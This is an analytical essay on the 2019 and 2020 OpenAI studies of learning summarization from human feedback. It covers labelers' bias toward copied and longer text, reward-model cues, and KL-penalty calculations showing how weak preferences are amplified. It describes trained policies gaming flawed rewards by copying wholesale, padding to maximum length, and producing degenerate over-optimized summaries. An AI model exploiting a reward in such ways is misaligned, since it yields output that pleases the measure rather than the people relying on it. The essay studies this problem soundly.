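The policy's Reddit summaries are nearly three times as long as the references on average. On news the gap is much smaller, and the reference for the Google article is slightly longer than the policy's summary. The average of 56 tokens that See and colleagues report for news references, counting punctuation, also suggests that a typical reference was about as long as the policy's summaries. The main policy beat the references by more on Reddit (96%) than on news (84%), as one would expect if length helped. But the Reddit references were also sloppier, and six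 examples are very few.

On Reddit, the policy trained from the supervised model copied little and was only slightly more accurate than the supervised model, with 11 accurate summaries out of 30 against 8. Yet it won 20% of posts against the main policy and 25% against lead-3, while the supervised model won 3% against each. The supervised model's three printed Reddit summaries have 12, 4 and 57 words. Those of the policy trained from it, which was subject to the length rule, have 57, 58 and 58. One of the policy's summaries says in both its first and last sentences that the singer is the poster's favorite artist. Extra length may explain some of the improvement, although training on human choices could also have improved the summaries in other ways.

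It is also unclear whether labelers saw the shortest summaries. The researchers say they discarded any sample without a line break in the required range before showing summaries to people, and several of the printed samples would fail that test. If they applied this rule to the supervised model during evaluation, labelers never compared a 4-word summary with a 56-word one, and length had much less effect on these results.

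Labelers had little chance to favor length in the training comparisons, because the longest of four candidates could exceed the shortest by at most 20 tokens. OpenAI released human labels from its experiments, according to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Those labels could be used to test whether labelers favored the longer candidates within that range. Ziegler and colleagues published no such analysis, so the idea that length helped remains an inference from a few samples. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on news the policy beat reference summaries of similar length.

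### Why the problem came to light late

Scale AI tested labelers with benchmark questions. A small group of trusted labelers first learned the task from the researchers' instructions. Scale took questions on which several of them agreed, mixed these in with the real ones, and dropped freelancers who did poorly on them. Sometimes it also checked answers against a few that the researchers supplied.

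This system could catch labelers who answered at random, but it was poorly suited to catching a shortcut that the trusted labelers also used. If they favored copies, their agreed answers did too, and a freelancer who chose the better paraphrase would have failed the test. Such a filter would produce high agreement like that seen among labelers on Reddit summaries, although the paper does not show that this happened.

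The benchmark questions also came from GPT-2 before training. At first they looked like the real questions, but as the policy changed, labelers could tell them apart. A labeler could then have taken care over the unfamiliar paraphrases in the benchmark questions and hurried through the copies in the rest.

Collecting labels during training made these problems harder to correct. The policy's training paused whenever labels ran short, so labelers had to answer quickly, typically within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. Three-quarters of the labels collected during training were due in its first half. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after a run had finished.

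The researchers also could not have detected the copying from their running measure of progress, which was the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's. If labelers favored copies, this share would have risen as the policy copied more, and the run would have looked successful.

The researchers accepted these difficulties because they believed that summarization required fresh labels, and the results gave this some support. The main policies beat those trained without fresh labels, only on comparisons of GPT-2's summaries, for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The researchers also thought the policies without fresh labels made more false statements. But labelers worked under the same time pressure on both sets of comparisons, so the study can't show whether slower labeling would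 have led to less copying.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had limited their results more than anything else. They planned to collect labels in batches instead, as the 2020 study did. They also suggested asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's faults instead of choosing a favorite summary. Two labelers who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real, and it is hard to describe a fault without reading the summary.

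## Copying re-examined in 2020: retrained labelers and the lead-3 result

Stiennon and colleagues, who included six of the 2019 paper's eight authors, rebuilt the labeling process for the 2020 study. The new labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the new policies did not copy wholesale. But labelers still rated lead-3 above the reference summaries for news articles, and this time the researchers examined the judgments and agreed with the labelers.

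### A slower way to collect labels

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, talked through disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. OpenAI says it eventually used about 80 contractors, all paid by the hour rather than by the summary. They came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

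New labelers first went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met minimum standards of speed and agreement. This left some pressure to be quick, but the hourly wage gave nobody a reason to work faster than the minimum.

Before seeing a post, labelers read the summaries and wrote down what they thought each one meant. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Someone who has already read the post tends to fill in what a summary leaves unclear, so writing down interpretations first brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. It probably also made copying less useful as a shortcut. In 2019, one policy copied a hypothetical example about a voting machine without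 the "E.g." that introduced it. A labeler who had written down that a machine miscounted votes would have had a good chance of noticing that this was only hypothetical in the post.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to compute agreement rates and to show labelers where they had differed from others. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the labelers who did worst. To detect gradual changes in labelers' standards, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. The win rates in these comparisons stayed roughly constant.

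The 2020 instructions asked labelers to consider six qualities, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence (whether the summary represented the post well), clarity (whether it was easy to read), accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The 2019 instructions had listed only faults that a copied sentence almost never has. The excerpt of the 2020 instructions that Stiennon and colleagues print still does not mention copying, and if anything its last item slightly favors copying by asking whether the summary has the same style as the post.

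### Agreement with the researchers

The 2020 paper defines a good summary by the researchers' own judgment, so a natural test of labelers was how often they chose the same summary as a researcher. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4%. These figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference.

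Guessing would produce 50% agreement with two options but only 25% with the four options used in 2019. To compare the years, one can subtract the chance rate from each agreement figure and divide the result by 100% minus the chance rate.

| Agreement beyond chance on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| Two labelers | 28% | 37% |

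The correction is rough, because choosing among four texts differs slightly from choosing between two, and leaving out the undecided cases raises the 2020 figures a little. Still, agreement between researchers and labelers tripled, while researchers agreed with each other about equally in both years, which suggests that the comparisons were about equally hard.

In 2019, two labelers agreed with each other more often than either did with a researcher, which suggested that labelers shared a standard of their own. In 2020, two labelers agreed on 69% of these pairs, clearly less often than a labeler and a researcher did. This is hard to explain if labelers shared a shortcut that researchers did not.

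The 77% figure comes from a favorable subset. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 ± 3% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the pair.

| | Hardest pairs: two varied samples from one trained policy | Easiest pairs: a supervised model's summary and a reference |
|---|---|---|
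| A researcher and a labeler | About 65%, for the least proficient labelers | About 85%, for the most proficient labelers |
| Two researchers | About 65% | About 80% |

When researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. So they could settle most disagreements by talking, either because one of them had overlooked something or because they had adopted a common way of weighing faults. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons that enough labelers had answered. The team still usually paid for only one label per comparison because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

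Agreement was high partly because the researchers used their own choices to train labelers and dismissed people who kept choosing differently. If the researchers had favored copied text, this process would have passed that preference on to the labelers, and the agreement rate would have been just as high.

### Policies that copied less

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying differently from the 2019 team. They split each summary into bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, and found the longest series of bigrams that also occurs in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed. They divided the length of this series by the number of bigrams in the summary. If a post says "my dog ate the cake last night" and the summary says "my dog ate the whole cake", three of the summary's five bigrams match, so the overlap is 60%. A summary of sentences copied in order scores close to 100%.

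| Bigram overlap with the source | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 1.3 billion parameters | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Human-feedback policy, 1.3 billion | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Human-feedback policy, 6.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.2% |

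The supervised models and policies in the table learned to summarize only from Reddit posts, so the news column shows how they perform on unfamiliar material. An average overlap of about 50% is too low for copying on the scale of 2019, when the main policy copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and nearly all of those in its news summaries.

Training on human feedback raised overlap on Reddit by 4.3 points for the smaller policy and lowered it by 2.9 points for the larger one, and overlap on news moved in the same directions. A larger model may be better at rephrasing accurately, which would give labelers less reason to prefer its copied phrases. The smaller policy also ended farther from its supervised model (a KL divergence of 18 nats, against 14 for the larger one), so any bias in its reward had more effect. With one training run per size and no margins of error, the difference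 could also be due to chance.

Models can copy heavily without encouragement from labelers. The news references have an overlap of 36.8%, but a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them reached 66.0%. T5, a Google model also fine-tuned on the references, reached 68.8%.

### Labelers still leaned slightly toward copied text

A policy's output is indirect evidence about labelers, so the researchers also checked how often people chose the summary with the higher overlap in each pair. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same temperature. If copying were unrelated to people's choices, they would choose the higher-overlap summary 50% of the time.

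| Source of both summaries | Labelers chose the one with more overlap |
|---|---|
| 1.3-billion supervised model, Reddit | 58.0 ± 1.2% |
| 6.7-billion supervised model, Reddit | 56.4 ± 0.6% |
| 6.7-billion human-feedback policy, Reddit | 52.7 ± 2.1% |
| 6.7-billion supervised model trained on news, news | 49.6 ± 1.4% |

Labelers' preference for summaries that overlap more with the post is small on the supervised models' Reddit summaries, but much too large to be chance. Researchers shared it, choosing the summary with more overlap in 62.3 ± 4.1% of the pairs from the smaller model, at least as often as labelers did. It is more likely that summaries closer to the post contained fewer mistakes than that both groups used the same shortcut. This would also fit the weaker preference among summaries from the human-feedback policy, which made fewer errors for copying to prevent. But that policy's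 summaries may instead have differed less in how much they copied.

The reward model learned the labelers' preference for copied wording. In pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model of the same size scored the summary with more overlap higher 58.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning can magnify such a preference, yet the policy trained on that reward model copied less. Other properties must have raised the score more than copying did, and summaries with those properties must have copied less.

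### How much credit the labelers deserve

The fall in copying can't be credited to better labels alone, because the 2020 team changed several other things at the same time. It used larger policies and started them from supervised models instead of GPT-2. It also filtered the Reddit data, had labelers compare two options instead of four, and stopped collecting labels during training.

The starting model alone could explain most of the change. Even with the 2019 labelers, a policy that started from the supervised model copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences. So a 2020 policy trained on those labelers' choices would probably also have done little wholesale copying.

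In 2019, human feedback roughly doubled the share of copied sentences in the policy that started from the supervised model. In 2020, it increased copying in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was closer in size to GPT-2, and reduced it in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The two years' measures of copying differ, but this pattern suggests that model size mattered at least as much as the labelers.

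Stiennon and colleagues could have settled the matter by training one policy directly from a pretrained model and another on labels collected under the old procedure, but they did neither. The evidence that the labels themselves improved is stronger, because labelers' agreement with researchers does not depend on how a policy was later trained.

### Lead-3 beat the news references again

For news, labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing pairs. They gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 for overall quality and the reference summaries 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, averaging 475 characters against 314, and longer summaries tended to score higher because they covered more of the article.

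To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings. Among lead-3 summaries, each additional 100 characters went with a rating 0.34 higher. Shortening the average lead-3 summary by 161 characters would then give

$$6.23 - 1.61 \times 0.34 \approx 5.68$$

This is still 0.14 above the references. By this estimate, length accounts for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap, or four-fifths of it.

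The estimate depends on which summaries one adjusts. Among the references, an additional 100 characters went with an increase of only 0.14 points. At that rate, references of 475 characters would average about 5.77, still well below lead-3's 6.23, and length would explain only a third of the gap. Perhaps the extra bullet points in long references added little that readers needed. Both calculations leave lead-3 with some advantage besides length, either 0.14 or 0.46 points. Neither tests what would happen if an editor shortened or lengthened a summary.

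Stiennon and colleagues then examined 143 of the judgments to see whether labelers had made a mistake. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. They had favored the reference by a similar margin in only 7. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and found that they made sense:

- In 13 cases, the reference omitted one of the article's key points. News websites often write these bullet points for someone who has already seen the headline, and the dataset does not include headlines.
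- In 10 cases, the reference contained information that was not in the article. To a labeler who has only the article, such information looks invented.

At least three references must have had both faults. Under the rating instructions, a summary with any unsupported statement could score at most 5 for accuracy. To be fair to the references, which had started out as bullet points, the researchers had also told labelers to place less weight on how smoothly sentences flowed.

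One of the paper's randomly chosen examples illustrates the problem with an article about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference explains that the robots have CCTV cameras for heads and that an artist built them for an earlier show, but it mentions neither the firm nor the event. The reference received a 3, while lead-3, which covers both, received a 7.

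The 7 looks generous, though. The first of lead-3's three sentences is about the women hired to attract visitors at other technology shows, which a summary could easily omit. A single sentence from the larger human-feedback policy named the firm, the robots and the event, but received only a 5. Labelers could be right to reject a reference and still give too much credit for extra text.

Dropping the 20 judgments would have improved the references' relative score by about half a point, which is most of the gap. But that calculation is one-sided because it keeps the 7 strong judgments in the references' favor. If the gap in this sample was also 0.69 and the strong judgments averaged 3.5 points in each direction, dropping all 27 would leave lead-3 ahead by nearly half a point. That would mean labelers also tended to favor lead-3 in the milder cases. The researchers do not report checking the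 milder cases, and they knew what the labelers had decided in the cases they did check.

### Other evaluations found the same faults

Their explanation fits well with studies by other groups. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had three people with experience in summarization research rate summaries of 100 articles from the same dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings included consistency, which means that the article supports the summary's facts, and relevance, which means that the summary includes only important content.

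| Average expert rating | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| NEUSUM, which selects whole sentences | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| BART, which writes its own sentences | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

Lead-3 beat the references on all four qualities. NEUSUM's summaries also consist entirely of copied sentences, but they scored about the same as the references on coherence and relevance, so the experts were not simply rewarding copying. Copying did help with consistency. Lead-3 probably also benefited because a journalist had written its three sentences to follow one another. Length may have helped too, because Fabbri and colleagues did not limit it, but the experts had instructions to penalize excess information.

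The study also suggests that careful readers can dislike the references too. Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same summaries, and the crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. One reference about a soccer player ends with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The crowd workers gave it 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 2.3. In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and reconsider large disagreements, which gave them more chance to catch such faults, although they may also have influenced one another.

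Links and other noise are too rare to explain the references' low ratings. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found such noise in 4.19% of the dataset's test examples. Even if all those references had received the lowest possible coherence score, they would account for only about 0.13 of the 0.90-point gap between the references and lead-3.

Unsupported information is more common. In the manual analysis in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021), 18% of the news references mentioned people, things or facts that were missing from the article. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether articles supported their references, and on average 84% of the judgments were that they did. So roughly one reference in six has this fault. The dataset is still the cleanest of the three in the 2021 analysis.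 In XSum, which uses the opening sentence of BBC articles as the reference, the share was 55%, counting a few incomplete summaries.

Lead-3 may also have an unfair advantage on this dataset. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) reports that the article text sometimes includes headlines and picture captions by mistake. In many articles, the fourth sentence is "scroll down for video", and the three sentences before it often summarize the whole story. Similar sentences often appear again later, which suggests that the first three were not part of the main text. In such cases, a labeler who chose lead-3 was in effect choosing a summary by the newspaper's own staff.

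### Better human summaries closed the gap

If the references lost because they were poor summaries, good human summaries should do better. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 per article to summarize articles from XSum and the CNN and Daily Mail dataset in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers gave the new summaries 4.39 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The original references for the two datasets had averaged 3.59 and 3.45.

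The freelancers rephrased heavily without being told to. The average stretch of copied text in their summaries was about 2 words long, compared with 12 in summaries from Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model. Both kinds of summary averaged just over 50 words. Six annotators compared 100 pairs and overall preferred the two equally, so they showed no general preference for more copying when the summaries were good and about the same length.

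One annotator, who had also written heavily rephrased summaries for the study, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see an "intriguing gap" between how people write and what they choose. The evidence for this gap is thin, since 100 coin tosses would give at least 57 heads about one time in ten. The six annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, so individual taste probably mattered more than any shared view of copying.

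### The 2019 verdict fares better on Reddit

Ziegler and colleagues had taken the labelers' preference for copies and lead-3 over human summaries as proof that labelers were not judging the intended quality. That inference was too quick for news, because careful readers also prefer lead-3 to the human-written reference summaries and have good reasons to, given the references' faults. Some of the 2019 labelers may still have been looking only for copied text, but their preference for lead-3 on news doesn't show that they were.

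The faults of news websites' bullet points can't explain what happened on Reddit, where labelers in 2019 preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple extractive baselines did poorly on Reddit posts. They print labelers' ratings for three randomly chosen posts, including ratings of lead-2, the first two sentences:

| Post | Reference, overall | Lead-2, overall | Lead-2, accuracy | Lead-2, coverage |
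|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed work schedule | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| An uncertain new relationship | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A boyfriend's video game habit | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

In the last post, a woman asks what to do about a boyfriend who neglects his studies and their relationship for a game. The lead-2 summary is a greeting to Reddit and a statement that the couple have had a great year together. It is true to the post, and a labeler who selected whatever was copied would have chosen it. The 2020 labelers gave it full marks for accuracy but a 2 overall.

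Three posts is a small sample, and the comparison with 2019 is imperfect. The 2020 team had removed very short references, which were often poor, and a two-sentence baseline omits more than a three-sentence one. The reward models offer a broader check because they were trained on tens of thousands of choices by labelers. The larger model scored the reference above lead-2 in 74% of cases and above lead-3 in 56%. Both figures are far higher than the 3% of posts on which the 2019 labelers had preferred the reference to lead-3. But adding a third copied sentence raised the opening's share of wins from 26% to 44%. The extra sentence may have helped by adding more of the story or by making the summary longer.

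## Summarization in 2020: labelers, reward model and policy favored length

OpenAI reported that its 2020 policies came to write summaries of the maximum length, although the labelers' instructions included conciseness, fifth in a list of six qualities. In individual comparisons, labelers favored the longer summary only slightly. The preference seems to have grown mainly after that, somewhat in the reward model and much more during policy training.

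### Labelers leaned slightly toward longer summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured the preference for length in the same pairs they had used to study copying. They counted how often labelers chose the longer summary and how often a reward model scored it higher. Again, 50% would mean no preference.

| Source of both summaries | Labelers chose the longer one | The 6.7-billion reward model scored the longer one higher |
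|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion supervised model, Reddit | 54.4 ± 1.3% | 54.3 ± 2.3% |
| 6.7-billion supervised model, Reddit | 56.9 ± 0.6% | 60.3 ± 1.1% |
| 6.7-billion human-feedback policy, Reddit | 55.8 ± 2.2% | 59.8 ± 2.2% |
| 6.7-billion supervised model trained on news, news | 62.4 ± 1.4% | 64.7 ± 1.4% |

The researchers chose the longer summary in 55.5 ± 4.3% of the pairs from the smaller supervised model. They may have shared the labelers' preference for length, but they judged too few pairs to tell. This preference was separate from the slight preference for copied wording, since the longer summary had more overlap in only about half of the supervised models' Reddit pairs.

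Labelers may have favored length more on news because the news summaries varied more in length. The model that wrote them produced summaries averaging 300 characters, with a standard deviation of 103. When models trained on Reddit summarized news, the standard deviation was only 30 to 34 characters.

Labelers had a good reason to like longer summaries. A post could run to 512 tokens, and even a summary at the length limit was less than a tenth of that. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, the models that scored high on coverage, meaning how much of the important information they included, also scored high overall. The human-feedback policies beat the supervised models in every category, especially coverage.

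These ratings don't prove that labelers valued coverage, since a labeler impressed by a long summary might have raised both scores. The rating form also had no category for conciseness. The rubric set a coverage score of 4 for a summary that lacked an important fact, but no deduction for unnecessary words. For the post about a boyfriend's video game habit, labelers gave 7s in every category to both the supervised model's 18-word summary and the larger human-feedback policy's 27-word one.

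One published comparison shows how a careful labeler could choose the longer summary. The writer of the post is afraid of crying while shopping for a wedding dress with a future mother-in-law, and is also struggling to organize the bridal party. One summary, at 14 words, is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law, which leaves out most of the post. The other has 26 words and covers both the dress and the bridal party, but it wrongly describes the writer as doubtful about trying on dresses at all. Four labelers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the tradeoff between accuracy and coverage, and a reasonable person could prefer either summary.

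### Did the reward model exaggerate the preference?

For pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, the reward model favored the longer one 60.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% for labelers. The reward model seems to exaggerate the labelers' preference for length, though some of the gap could come from inconsistency among labelers. The reward model always gives a summary the same score. Two labelers who judged the same pair from the supervised model agreed only 70.8% of the time, and random disagreement pulls a measured preference toward 50%.

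A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that labelers share an underlying preference about each pair, and that each of them departs from it at random, equally often. If two labelers agree at a rate $a$ and choose the longer summary at a rate $\ell$, their underlying preference favors the longer summary at a rate

$$L = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\ell-\frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2a-1}}$$

This gives 61% for the larger supervised model, almost exactly the reward model's figure, and 57%, 63% and 71% for the other three rows of the table, each higher than the reward model's figure for the same row. So a reward model that had learned the labelers' preferences perfectly could have favored length at least as much as the real one did. The calculation is rough, because some disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. Majority votes among labelers should contain less noise, but they are inconclusive.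 They favored the longer summary 61%, 55%, 80% and 58% of the time in the four rows, with margins of error between 4 and 9 points.

### The edit test

A second experiment separated length from quality more directly. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers then compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which, and the reward models scored both.

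| How often the edited version won | Humans | 6.7-billion reward model | 1.3-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that shortened the summary | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Edits that lengthened the summary | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

The larger reward model did as well as people on improvements that lengthened a summary, but ten percentage points worse on improvements that shortened one. For shortening edits, the paper's main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, and doesn't explain why these figures differ from its table. Most likely, the reward model gave some credit for length itself, which offset its other errors on lengthening edits and added to them on shortening edits. A reward model that was simply inaccurate should have done worse on both kinds of edit, and inconsistent labelers would have lowered the human figure rather than the reward model's.

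People also favored shortening edits less often than lengthening ones, by about 12 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the reward model. About half of the reward model's gap was already present in human judgments. Part of the human gap may be legitimate, because adding a missing fact probably improves a summary more than trimming a few words does. The overall averages imply that only about a quarter of the labelers' attempts to improve a summary made it shorter.

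A larger reward model did not reduce the bias. Going from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters raised both figures by 2.4 points and left the difference between them at 23.2 points. The researchers don't report the number of edits or margins of error, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

### Other cues that the reward model wrongly rewarded

The researchers also wrote deliberately bad summaries and checked whether the reward models scored them lower. One test compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, which adds length but no information. The repeated title scored higher 41.6% of the time with the larger reward model and 15.4% of the time with the smaller one. The larger model's rate was close to the 50% expected if repetition made no difference, perhaps because few of its training summaries repeated themselves so completely.

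In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher 65.7% of the time, and the larger one did so 25.5% of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and their writers often wanted advice, so a closing question was usually a good sign, and the smaller model rewarded it even where it was out of place. Length could have become a cue in the same way.

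The reward models had learned much more than such cues. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original summary higher 97.4% of the time. But it also scored three random sentences from a post above the reference summary 40.5% of the time. Length may be part of the reason, although sentences taken from a post also have the advantage of being accurate.

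### How a 55% preference can become 98%

The policies favored length far more uniformly than the labelers did, and they also wrote longer summaries of news articles, which were not part of their training on human feedback. The larger policy's news summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the supervised model it started from. The smaller policy's averaged 166, up from 138.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a slight preference could have this effect. As before, the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting model. For a longer summary $y_L$ and a shorter summary $y_S$ of the same post, dividing one probability by the other gives

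$$\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_L|x)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_S|x)}=\frac{\rho(y_L|x)}{\rho(y_S|x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_L)-r(x,y_S)}{\beta}\right)$$

If labelers choose the longer summary with probability $p$, an accurate reward model scores it higher by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the pairwise loss treats score gaps as log odds. Substituting this gap gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_L|x)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_S|x)}=\frac{\rho(y_L|x)}{\rho(y_S|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

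A 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2, which is small on the reward model's scale. In the paper's examples of minor edits, which the researchers selected for their sizable effect, changing a few words or characters moved the score by 0.5 to 1.0. But with $\beta$ at 0.05, the exponent is 20, and 55/45 to the 20th power is about 55. Two summaries that were equally likely at the start therefore end up at odds of 55 to 1, so the policy writes the longer one 98% of the time. If the longer summary had been ten times less likely at the start, the policy would still write it 85% of the time.

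The researchers trained policies with several values of $\beta$. The table below shows the formula's result for each value, assuming a 55% preference and two summaries that start out equally likely. The last column gives the KL divergence that the training runs reached. The first run used an earlier reward model and supervised model than the others.

| $\beta$ | Ideal odds for the longer summary | Share of the time the policy writes it | KL divergence in the actual runs |
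|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 1.8 nats |
| 0.10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 14 to 19 nats |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Under this interpretation, setting $\beta$ to 0.05 gives one weak 55–45 preference the weight of 20 independent observations that all favored the same option.

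The KL penalty does little to prevent this because a policy can change the length of its summaries with only a small KL divergence. Suppose the starting model writes long summaries one time in ten. A policy that always writes them, and otherwise changes nothing, has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.12 points of reward. If long summaries score 0.2 points higher, the change raises the average score by 0.18, which is more than the penalty. The larger policy's total KL divergence was 14 nats, far more than such a change requires.

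### How far the calculation applies

The 98% describes an idealized optimum, which training may not reach. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO approximates this optimum when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on output quality as stopping training early. The formula may therefore be only a rough guide to where a real run ends. Researchers can approximate the ideal policy's behavior without any training, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) did by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. A similar calculation with the 2020 models would show how much of the growth in length the formula accounts for.

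The calculation also compares two summaries that differ in only one respect, while real summaries differ in accuracy and coverage too. Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable trait of a text, including length. A trait becomes more common under the ideal policy exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's outputs. Because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores, a few very high-scoring short summaries could outweigh a small average advantage for long ones.

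The trained policy depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that two reward models can rank every pair of texts identically and still produce different policies if one model's scores are more spread out. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The percentages in the first table reflect only which summary scored higher, so they can't show how strongly the reward pushed the policy toward longer summaries.

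Whether 98% would be a mistake depends on what the 55% represents. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats a policy as ideal if it produces each response as often as people prefer it. By that standard, the policy should write the longer summary 55% of the time. But if labelers slightly prefer the longer summary of every post, a policy that always writes it satisfies the majority every time. If instead the longer summary is better for 55% of posts and the shorter one for the rest, a good reward model should distinguish these posts, and the policy's summaries should vary in length. The summaries converged on the maximum length, which suggests that the reward model had mostly learned an average preference. However, the limit was so short that nearly every post may have had something more worth adding.

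The labelers' approval of the finished policies can't show which of these explanations is correct. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter objected that the labelers who supplied the training choices apparently also did the final evaluation, so any bias toward length would recur there. The researchers did adjust for length, which lowered the larger policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 70% to 65%.

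### Pushing the reward much further

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward by training policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with a range of KL penalties, then having labelers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization, under weaker penalties, kept raising the predicted reward, but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had a predicted reward roughly equal to the 99th percentile among reference summaries.

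The paper includes samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. One sample begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The full sample is 34 words long, twice the length of the reference summary, which says that the poster wants to learn gymnastics. The policy also used "stubbornly", "postponees" and "negatively effecting" in summaries of unrelated posts. As in the 2019 style tasks, nothing in the reward discouraged repeating the same phrases across summaries.

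At least six of the printed samples end in "pls" or "pls halp". These endings resemble the misplaced requests for advice that the smaller reward model favored, although the researchers found that preference in a later version. They describe the samples as long and poor but roughly faithful to the posts.

Length can explain only part of this failure. Once a policy writes at the maximum length, it can raise its score further only by changing the words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimization in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization in those methods and may have made it worse.

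Gao and colleagues studied over-optimization on a much larger scale by replacing the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized policies against those, and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. That score again rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while a larger policy over-optimized about as much as a smaller one. However, the gold model was itself trained on human choices. If its scores were too high for longer summaries, extra length would have counted as an improvement.

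## How the 2020 study adjusted its results for length

Labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the reference summaries 70% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues knew that their policies wrote longer summaries than the references and that labelers tended to prefer longer ones. They therefore restricted the length of the reference summaries in advance, and afterward they estimated how the policies would have done if their summaries had been the same length as the references.

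### The filter on reference summaries

The team kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. This rule, together with checks for profanity and for openings such as "Edit" or "P.S.", removed 57% of the posts that had passed the earlier filters.

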